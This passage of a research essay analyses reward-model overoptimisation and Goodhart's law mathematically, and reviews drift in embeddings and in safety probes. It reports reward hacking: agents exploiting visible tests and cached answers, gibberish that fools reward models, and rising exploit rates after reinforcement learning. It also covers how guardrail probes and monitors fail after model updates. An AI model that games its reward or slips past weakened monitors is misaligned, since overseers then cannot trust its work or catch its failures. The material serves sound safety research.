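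U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε,

so optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε. A large loss requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. Wentworth's examples are the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and Soviet factories that produced huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because the state rewarded them for quantity.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't establish where the proxy has to be wrong. The bad outcome could be strange, like a snake farm, or it could look like any other. A proxy can also be crude everywhere. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth's partner recalls deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and predictably shifting to lighter books, a familiar kind of reading.

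In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), so utility falls from 6 to 4.25. The proxy measures happiness perfectly throughout. The harm comes from leaving out beauty, which the optimiser gives up to get more happiness.

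*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, of which only the extremal kind requires unfamiliar territory by definition. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own, such as the snake farmers.

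### An enormous error at an ordinary distance

The linear score ⟨w, x⟩ from the discussion of adversarial examples can also represent how much a reward model overrates an input x, with negative values meaning that it underrates x. Inputs again follow a standard Gaussian with 1,000 coordinates, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary inputs.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. If we apply it to the error alone, the best of 1,000 samples has an error of about 3.2. The error rises very slowly with more samples, to about 4.9 for the best of a million and about 7 for the best of a trillion.

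A directed search does far better because it can move along w, the direction that gives the largest error for an input of a given length. Ordinary inputs have a length of about 31.6, so the search can reach x = 31.6w, which has an error of 31.6. If the weights in w are all equal, every coordinate of this input is 1, an ordinary value for a standard Gaussian.

The directed search doesn't need more data than best-of-1,000 sampling, either. The error is linear, so the scores of 1,000 random inputs are enough to solve for w. Best-of-1,000 sampling uses the same scores only to pick the highest-scoring input. A search with access to the gradient gets w from a single calculation.

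The input is the same distance from the centre as ordinary data, so checking that distance won't reveal the problem. Checking its likelihood won't either, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre. For the same reason, the input belongs to the typical set if we define that set by surprise (negative log density).

Yet a random input would have an error this large only about once in 10²¹⁹ draws, so the input is extremely unusual in the direction w. But every ordinary input is just as extreme in the direction from the centre to that input, so we can't flag inputs just for being extreme in some direction. We have to choose the direction in advance, and developers who knew w could subtract the error from the reward.

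The search doesn't have to reach that point. Turning an ordinary input six degrees towards w, without changing its length, typically produces an error of 3.3, as much as the best of 1,000 samples. Turning it 30 degrees produces an error of 15.8.

Whether this does any harm depends on how the error relates to true quality. Suppose quality is ⟨v, x⟩, where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to w, and the proxy is the sum of quality and error. Maximising the proxy over inputs of ordinary length then yields a quality of 22.4 and an error of 22.4. If the error is three times as large on every input, the proxy reaches 100 but quality reaches only 10, out of a possible 31.6. In cases like these, known as regressional Goodhart, much of the optimisation goes into raising the error, but quality still rises from its starting average of zero.

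*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls a similar Gaussian case "benign" because the expected goal grows without limit even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Quality falls only if whatever raises the error also lowers quality, as the pursuit of happiness eventually does in Neth's example.

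*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a more general way for this to happen. It represents each policy as a point in a many-sided shape, with coordinates for how often the policy takes each action in each state. The proxy and true rewards are both linear over the whole shape. Away from the edges, climbing the proxy also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At an edge, the climb has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The fall is caused by the limit on which policies are possible, not by the proxy becoming less accurate in some distant region. The post illustrates this with flat drawings. One commenter pointed out that two random reward vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes such a fall the general case, but called the assumption of random rewards extremely dubious.

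### What a KL penalty buys

Developers often try to keep a policy near home by charging it for its KL divergence from the original model. For the Gaussian error above, we can calculate exactly how much error a policy can reach with a given divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from a standard inequality that holds for any function f:

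E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^f].

Here π is the policy and π₀ the original model. Let f be t times the error, for some t > 0, and let K be the KL budget. The error follows a standard bell curve under π₀, so the last term is t²/2. Dividing by t gives

E_π[error] ≤ K/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K), so the mean error can be at most √(2K). Moving the whole Gaussian a distance m along w reaches this limit, because it gives a mean error of m with K = m²/2 nats. A mean error of 31.6 therefore requires 500 nats.

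Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. No policy with that divergence could get an error above 3.4, so the 3.2 from best-of-n sampling is close to the maximum. However, the divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n.

Moving the whole Gaussian by 31.6 also raises the typical length of an input to 44.7, which a check on length would catch. A policy can avoid this by changing only the directions of its inputs. Its mean error can then reach about √(d(1 − e^(−2K/d))) in d dimensions. For d = 1,000, keeping ordinary lengths barely reduces the mean error the policy can reach until the budget K is very large.

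| KL budget (nats) | Largest mean error | Largest mean error at ordinary lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 31.6 | 25.1 |

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a total of 500 nats over 1,000 tokens averages only half a nat per token. For comparison, if the original model is equally likely to write either of two words, always choosing the same one adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

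The example also works for text. Suppose that at each of 1,000 positions the original model is equally likely to write either of two words. The reward model overrates one of them by 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 and underrates the other by the same amount. The total error of a random response then has a standard deviation of 1, as before. Choosing the overrated word every time produces a total error of 31.6, with a KL divergence of 693 nats from the original model. Every possible response has the same probability under the original model, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the worst exploit has exactly the same perplexity as an ordinary response.

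*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Under the best policy for a KL-penalised reward, the relative probability of two outputs a and b is

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β),

where r is the proxy reward and β the strength of the penalty. If the original model is equally likely to produce a and b, only the proxy reward separates them. The penalty makes it expensive to concentrate on a few outputs, but it doesn't favour outputs that the reward model judges correctly. In the Gaussian example, the best policy has a mean error of 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is an error of 10 for 50 nats, or a twentieth of a nat per token.

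This calculation assumes that the error is spread over many independent choices. If it depended on only ten pairs of words, with each choice adding or subtracting 1/√10, the standard deviation would still be 1 but the largest possible error would be 3.2. One response in 1,024 would have it, and best-of-1,000 sampling would find one 62% of the time. With few dimensions, a directed search therefore has little advantage over random sampling. Researchers would need to measure how many independent directions a real reward model's errors have.

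### When rare errors are enormous

The limit of √(2K) also depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Financial returns are an example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty gives no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed. For any target M and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has a mean error above M and a KL divergence below ε.

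The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. Such errors are at least t in size, so they add at least about c to the mean. The cost is at most about

−(c/t) ln P(error > t).

If the error is heavy-tailed, −ln P(error > t) grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold t rises. If the error follows a bell curve, −ln P(error > t) grows like t²/2, so the required divergence rises with t.

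For example, suppose a policy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs and average 1.5 million. A second policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs, but otherwise behaves the same, has a mean error about 15 higher. Its KL divergence from the first policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the first policy's errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same increase in the mean would require a divergence of about 112 nats.

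On average, this policy differs little from the original model. Nearly all its outputs are ordinary, but a few are ones the original model would almost never produce. A monitor that checks each output could therefore detect unusual outputs that are not apparent from an average, provided that its measure of unusualness distinguishes them from the rest.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models and show that the policy's true utility may be no better than the original model's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, however, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit, as long as utility has no upper bound. This can fail if the error is not independent of utility. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only among mediocre outputs, those with utilities between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then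 mostly finds mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because the proxy scores excellent outputs accurately.

They also tested two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic source, Starling's rewards also looked roughly normal.

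Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a gradient-based optimiser. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the tests measured rewards rather than errors and covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A better search might find larger rewards, and an agent that earns its reward by trading stocks could face heavy tails from the start.

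### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known experiments on proxy rewards predate this theorem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which updates the policy itself.

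The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and
R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.) By the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about ten nats.

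Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings.

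They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall. In their example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so a reward model could keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Their evidence was indirect. If quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent and normal, the gold reward should keep rising with the proxy, so something else had to explain the fall. The cause could be unfamiliar outputs or a dependence between error and quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* favours dependence, because the reward models it tested seemed to have light tails.

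The usual story doesn't explain the best-of-n results well. The proxies were trained on pairs of the policy's own responses, and best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses written by the same kind of policy. Even a response chosen from 1,000 for its proxy score is still a sample from that kind of policy, unusual only in how high it scores. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, so the usual story may explain more of what happens there.

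This pattern can appear even when the reward model isn't a separate network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, when GPT-4's judgements of the responses replace the gold reward.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this fitted the results far better than M or √M did, but only slightly better than ln M (R² = 0.992, compared with 0.990).

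Their theory treats the responses as independent draws from a bell curve, which the optimiser ranks using limited preference data. It includes no distances between responses and no gradual loss of accuracy away from the training data. It still predicts that gains level off once the KL budget exceeds roughly ln M, because the optimiser can't use the data to identify better responses. A plateau therefore doesn't show that the policy has entered an unfamiliar region. The theory sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold reward would fall after rising.

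### Were the exploits unusual?

Some recent studies have checked whether outputs that exploit a reward model stand out from other outputs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each response into a vector that keeps information relevant to human preferences and discards the rest. They then measured how far these vectors lay from those of responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. They used Mahalanobis distance, which divides the displacement along each principal direction by the data's standard deviation in that direction. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploits were clear outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. They did not find this pattern in a standard reward model.

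The linear example suggests why compression could help. In a standard Gaussian, Mahalanobis distance is distance from the centre, so with 1,000 coordinates the exploit at 31.6w is about as far out as an ordinary input. But if a compressed vector kept only ten coordinates, including the one along w, ordinary inputs would be about 3.2 from the centre and the exploit would still be 31.6 away. Detection then depends on the compression keeping the exploit's direction. The GPT-4 labels also relied on common patterns of exploitation, so the results are weaker evidence about exploits that nobody would recognise.

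Penalising this distance during training also worked better than a KL penalty in several comparisons. In one, GPT-4 judged answers to helpfulness prompts from two versions of Llama2-7B trained with the same reward model. The version trained with the distance penalty beat the one trained with the KL penalty 57% of the time and lost 13% of the time, with ties in the rest.

Other exploits look strange to any reader. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that optimised gibberish can outscore good answers. They also found that random tokens score poorly, so strangeness alone doesn't produce a high reward.

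Exploits by agents that use tools can be much less conspicuous. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which models exploited visible tests or cached answers. Looking at tests is normal for a coding agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that had undergone further reinforcement learning, on identical multi-step tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

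If training changed only how often a policy used an exploit, raising the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%, the policy's KL divergence from the original model would be about 0.3 nats per task. The real divergence between the two models is surely much larger, since training changed many other things. But a 23-fold increase in exploitation doesn't require a large departure from the original model if that model already uses the exploit occasionally.

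In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for something unusual in the training process instead of the outputs. When the model learned to exploit the reward, the main directions of its parameter updates changed much more than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from a clean reference run delayed the exploitation. This measure doesn't require the outputs to look unusual, but it does need a clean run for comparison.

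In one experiment, the model had no unfamiliar territory to enter. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model could give only 100 answers, the strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one throughout training. An automatic checker rewarded the right answer to each problem and, by design, one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded answers on average.

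In theory, training with a KL penalty should leave that share the same as in the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), and all rewarded answers have the same r, so their relative probabilities don't change.

Actual training departed from this in both directions. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, which was not clearly above the starting level. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates each update from sampled answers, the share in the second case rose by 66 percentage points. The number of problems matters because they all share the model's parameters. Training on a problem where the checker accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and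 training on one where the checker rejects it makes the model less likely to do so. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems the wrong answer was accepted on.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some studies find that language models inherit exploitation and others find that training amplifies it, though they haven't tested the idea on large models. In their small model, when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, a strong KL penalty kept exploitation at its original level, whereas training without the penalty would have reduced it. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

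They also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across problems. After training, accuracy was higher with the first repair than with the second, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 points at a larger one. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

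## How far do text embeddings drift, and what breaks when they do?

Text embeddings drift when the texts change, for example because people start writing about new subjects, or when a developer replaces the model, which gives the same text a different vector. In both cases, researchers can measure how far the vectors have moved and what has stopped working, so they can test the belief that error grows smoothly with distance from the training data.

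### Measuring drift

The simplest measure of drift is the distance between the centroids (averages) of two sets of embeddings, but some distance arises by chance. If embeddings had 1,000 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, the centroids of two samples of 100 texts from the same source would be about √(2 × 1,000/100) ≈ 4.5 apart. This measure also doesn't detect a change in which the vectors spread out around the same centroid.

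Nearest-neighbour distance reveals that kind of change. It is the average distance from each vector to, say, its tenth-closest neighbour in the same sample. It grows when a cloud of vectors spreads out and stays the same when the whole cloud moves.

A two-sample test checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one coordinate at a time and finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Testing K coordinates gives K chances of a false alarm, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/K to count as a shift.

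Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the coordinates at once. It gives each pair of points a similarity k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²/s), where s sets the scale, and calculates

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one sample and y and y′ from the other. The result is close to zero if points are as similar across the samples as within them.

A third method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and checks whether the classifier beats chance on new points. This can work well when many coordinates each shift slightly, as in the earlier example, where 1,000 coordinates each shift by 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 points from each distribution, testing the coordinates one by one would usually miss the shift, but a classifier that projects new points onto the line between the two sample means would classify about 82% of them correctly.

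Rabanser and colleagues detected shift best by reducing each image to the outputs of a network already trained to classify such images, then testing those outputs. They also point out that distributions shift constantly and that many shifts do no harm, so a positive test is not enough to conclude that anything will break.

The best test depends on the kind of change. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared tests on Gaussians with 2 to 2,500 dimensions. MMD and a test of the means did best when the centre had moved. When the spread had changed, the best test pooled the samples and counted the reference points whose nearest neighbour was also a reference point.

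An older version of this test counts matches in both samples, and it almost completely failed to detect a change in spread. Suppose one cloud in 1,000 dimensions is 10% wider than the other. Two points from the narrower cloud are about 44.7 apart, points from different clouds about 47.0, and two points from the wider cloud about 49.2. Most points in either cloud therefore have their nearest neighbour in the narrower one. Matches become more common in the narrower sample and rarer in the wider one, so the total barely changes. A drawing of two blobs would suggest otherwise, because points on the outskirts of the wider blob mostly have neighbours from their own blob.

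### Twelve years of web text

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) report the most extensive measurements of how texts change over time. They studied three collections of web pages for training language models: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. The longest runs from 2013 to 2025. They embedded documents from each year with a fixed model and measured how far the centroid of each year's embeddings lay from the 2013 centroid.

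The distance grew almost every year in all three collections and with all three embedding models tested. Drift within a single collection reached roughly the distance between the 2013 parts of DCLM and Nemotron, and half the distance between the 2013 parts of FineWeb and DCLM. All three collections are filtered versions of the same source, Common Crawl, so the comparison shows only that a few years can matter as much as the choice of filter.

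Most of the drift was movement of the centroid. With two of the embedding models, the average distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than 10% of the distance the centroid moved. This seems to fit the drawing of a blob that slides sideways, but a centroid can also move when only the proportions of different kinds of text change. If a collection has two clusters and the second cluster's share rises from 50% to 60%, the centroid moves towards the second by a tenth of the distance between the two clusters.

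Something like this probably happened, because Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of subjects changed over the years. The sharpest yearly change came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more of the web and the number of websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two datasets. AI-written text can't explain the long-term trend, which began well before 2022, but it may have sped up the drift since then.

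To find out whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year of each collection and tested it on every other year. If L(s, t) is the loss on texts from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) accounts for some years' texts being harder to predict than others. The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened.

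This is good evidence that error can grow smoothly with distance, at least for average loss over millions of tokens. But the excess loss was higher when a model trained on earlier texts predicted later ones than the other way round. The distance between two centroids is the same in both directions, so it can't fully determine the loss.

Accuracy on some tasks can also improve as texts get newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions sorted by date. Both versions were worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites when the questions were newer, but better at answering questions about the news.

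### Harmful shifts that are hard to detect

Web text from different years forms a single sequence, ordered by date. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of shift in computer code. It tested five models on seven programming tasks, varying the code's syntax, the names and other tokens in it, its author, its date or its programming language.

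They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance is 50%. The results ranged from almost perfect to almost useless:

| Task and shift | Best AUC for detection | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code, different programming language | 99% | Exact matches fell by more than 64 points |
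| Finding code from a description, different tokens | 87% | Ranking score fell by 12 to 41 points |
| Classifying code, different syntax | 59% | From a fall of 16 points to a rise of 2 |

The 99% comes from a score based on the probability the model assigned to the correct translation, and a deployed system wouldn't have that translation. A score based on the distance between embeddings reached only 68% on the same shift. The 87% comes from the score the search system uses to match descriptions with code, so this detector measured something the task depended on.

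Changes in syntax are the most worrying case. They lowered classification accuracy by 13 to 16 points on one set of Python programs, though accuracy rose slightly on another. No detector averaged more than 59% across several datasets. The shift hardly affected some of those datasets, so detection may have been better where accuracy fell most. But a user who saw only the detectors' scores would have little reason to expect a large fall in accuracy.

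Shi and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors before and after each shift. The average cosine between them was 0.940 in settings where every measure of performance fell, and 0.982 in the rest. The vectors tended to move more when performance fell, but the five models differed widely. RoBERTa's average was 0.984 in the settings where every measure fell, higher than the overall average for the rest. A developer therefore couldn't use a single cut-off to detect damage in all five models.

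### Changes in the directions a model uses

A cloud of vectors can start to vary in different directions even if its centre doesn't move. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measured this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For each kind of text, they found the 64 directions that account for most of the squared length of the model's activations, and they call the space these directions span the active subspace.

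If Π and Π′ are the projections onto two such subspaces, the distance between them is

Δ = ‖Π − Π′‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. It is zero when the subspaces are identical and √128 ≈ 11.3 when they are perpendicular. We can convert it to a shared fraction, 1 − Δ²/128.

Web text from after a model's training period gave distances of 4.8 to 7.7, meaning the subspaces overlapped by 54% to 82%. Financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false answers gave distances of 9.8 to 10.9, an overlap of only 8% to 25%. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 8% in GPT-2 Small and 3% in Pythia-1.4B, since random directions are nearly perpendicular. But the measure weights all 64 directions equally, including those that contribute little to the activations.

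Lim and colleagues studied how this affects a dictionary, a tool that rebuilds a model's activations from a limited set of learned directions to help researchers interpret them. They proved that the part of the activations a frozen dictionary fails to rebuild grows with Δ², between lower and upper limits that depend on the variances. But these limits can be far apart, and losing part of an activation doesn't always affect the model's predictions.

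In their results for one type of dictionary in GPT-2 Small, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's loss by 0.028 on newer web text, 0.020 on financial filings and 0.047 on the prompts designed to provoke false answers. The active subspace had moved much further for the filings than for the newer web text, yet the loss changed less. It had moved equally far for the filings and the prompts, but the loss changed more than twice as much for the prompts.

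### One degree or thirty-one?

All the drift described so far came from changing the texts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a model update instead. They embedded online comments with two Qwen models, scaled each vector to length 1, and trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments. To simulate the update, they altered the embeddings of new comments without retraining the classifier.

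They report that a drift of σ = 0.02, which they equate with about 1° of rotation, reduced the classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, while drift below σ = 0.01 reduced it by less than 5%. The 1° figure is wrong for the main kind of drift they simulated. The error matters because if a 1° change could do this, almost any update would endanger safety classifiers.

That drift adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 896 coordinates. The noise vector therefore has a length of about

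0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

compared with a length of 1 for the embedding. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the embedding turns by about arctan 0.60 ≈ 31°. A turn of 1° would need σ ≈ 0.0006. In two dimensions, the same σ would turn the embedding by only about 1°, so this is an error that low-dimensional intuition makes easy.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried two other kinds of drift, for which σ = 0.02 does mean a turn of 1° or 2°:

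| Simulated drift at σ = 0.02 | Length of the change | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every coordinate | 0.60 | 31° |
| One fixed vector added to every embedding | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| One partial rotation applied to every embedding | 0.03 | 1.8° |

A turn of 31° is larger than the angle of about 26° between two unrelated texts in the earlier example of embeddings with a big shared offset. Noise of this size could well damage a classifier, but it doesn't explain the sudden collapse. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, noise that lowers AUC from 85% to 80% at σ = 0.01 would lower it to about 72% at σ = 0.02 and 68% at σ = 0.028, where Sahoo and colleagues report 49.75%.

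Their explanation has the same problem. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and say that classification falls to chance below about 3. This ratio uses squares, so the signal is still 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise of that size would change the sign of only about 5% of scores.

The effect of the fixed vector is even harder to explain. A linear classifier gives an embedding z the score ⟨w, z⟩ + b. Adding σv to every embedding adds σ⟨w, v⟩ to every score, so the order of the comments stays the same. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 changes this only slightly, because for a random v the correction typically differs between comments by less than 0.1%. AUC depends only on the order, so it should hardly change. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUC to roughly 46–52% at the largest size they tested, and their analysis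 does not explain this.

The rotation should also have little effect at σ = 0.02. It changes the differences between embeddings by about 3% of their length, which would matter mainly if the classifier relied on directions in which the comments hardly vary.

Their warning about confidence is more plausible. Random noise raises some scores and lowers others without shrinking them overall, so a classifier can remain confident when it is wrong. In their experiment, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of errors were made with confidence above 0.8. Developers who monitored only average confidence could therefore miss a serious failure.

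All of this drift was simulated. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of real drift as unknown.

### What real model updates break

When a model changes, the distance between its old and new embeddings can be misleading. Suppose an update applies one rotation that turns every embedding by 90°. Every vector moves a long way, but the distances between texts stay the same. A search engine that re-embeds all its documents works as well as before, but one that compares new queries with old document vectors may find almost nothing relevant.

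*Drift-Adapter* (2025) demonstrates this with a drastic change, from averaged word vectors to a modern embedding model. Searching the old vectors with new queries achieved only 21% of the recall of a fully re-embedded collection. The main comparison used a less drastic change, and there a small network trained to translate between the two spaces achieved 99%, so most of the information was still present in different coordinates. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) gives the method's range as 95–99%.

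The closest real counterpart to the toxicity experiment is a probe, a linear classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to two successors of each, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason. The direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35°, but the old probes' AUC stayed similar.

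This turn is slightly larger than the 31° in the simulation. If the activations varied equally in all directions, a probe pointing 35° away from the best direction would keep cos 35° ≈ 82% of the separation between the two classes. A change shared by all texts preserves much of their order, while independent noise scrambles it.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how model updates affect a probe's threshold as well as its ranking of prompts. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the updated models, in 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates.

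The probe's AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but its false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts it flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

These results are compatible because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold. Adding a fixed vector to every embedding should have had this effect in the toxicity experiment. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises false alarms from 1% to 15%, and a shift of 0.27 raises them from 1% to 2%.

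Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores after the update. Their prediction of the change was within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77% of the 22 where the rate had moved. The damage can therefore be fairly predictable from how the scores move along the probe's one direction, even when it is hard to predict from the total movement in thousands of dimensions.

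Some updates do affect the ranking. Shire and Kim cite a study by Duan in which fine-tuning often reduced the AUC of old probes substantially. They also describe a study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which updates to a base model moved the threshold more than later updates did. This fits the idea that larger changes do more harm, but similarity between models does not reliably predict how well a probe will transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different language models and found that probes did not transfer better when the models' representations were better aligned.

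Shire and Kim's comparison of warning systems found that their reliability depends on what they measure. A check based on AUC caught only 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores caught most of them, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless cases. Estimating the false-alarm rate directly from stored benign prompts caught 92% of the changes and correctly cleared 90% of the harmless cases. Resetting the threshold with the same prompts required no new labels and brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

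## Have two-dimensional pictures misled researchers before?

Researchers have long drawn the training of neural networks as a walk over hills and valleys, and many biologists now plot cells as coloured clusters. Both pictures flatten something with hundreds or thousands of dimensions onto a page. Both have supported wrong conclusions, and the corrections to those conclusions later turned out to be partly wrong as well.

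### Hills and valleys

If a network had only two parameters, we could draw its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, as the height of a landscape. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. In this picture, it stops at the bottom of the nearest valley, a local minimum, even if there is a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge.

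*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) reports that researchers in the early days of the field believed networks were hard to train because they got stuck in poor local minima. This belief was one reason much of the machine-learning community had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. It came partly from experience, since training often did stall, and the two-dimensional drawing offered an obvious explanation.

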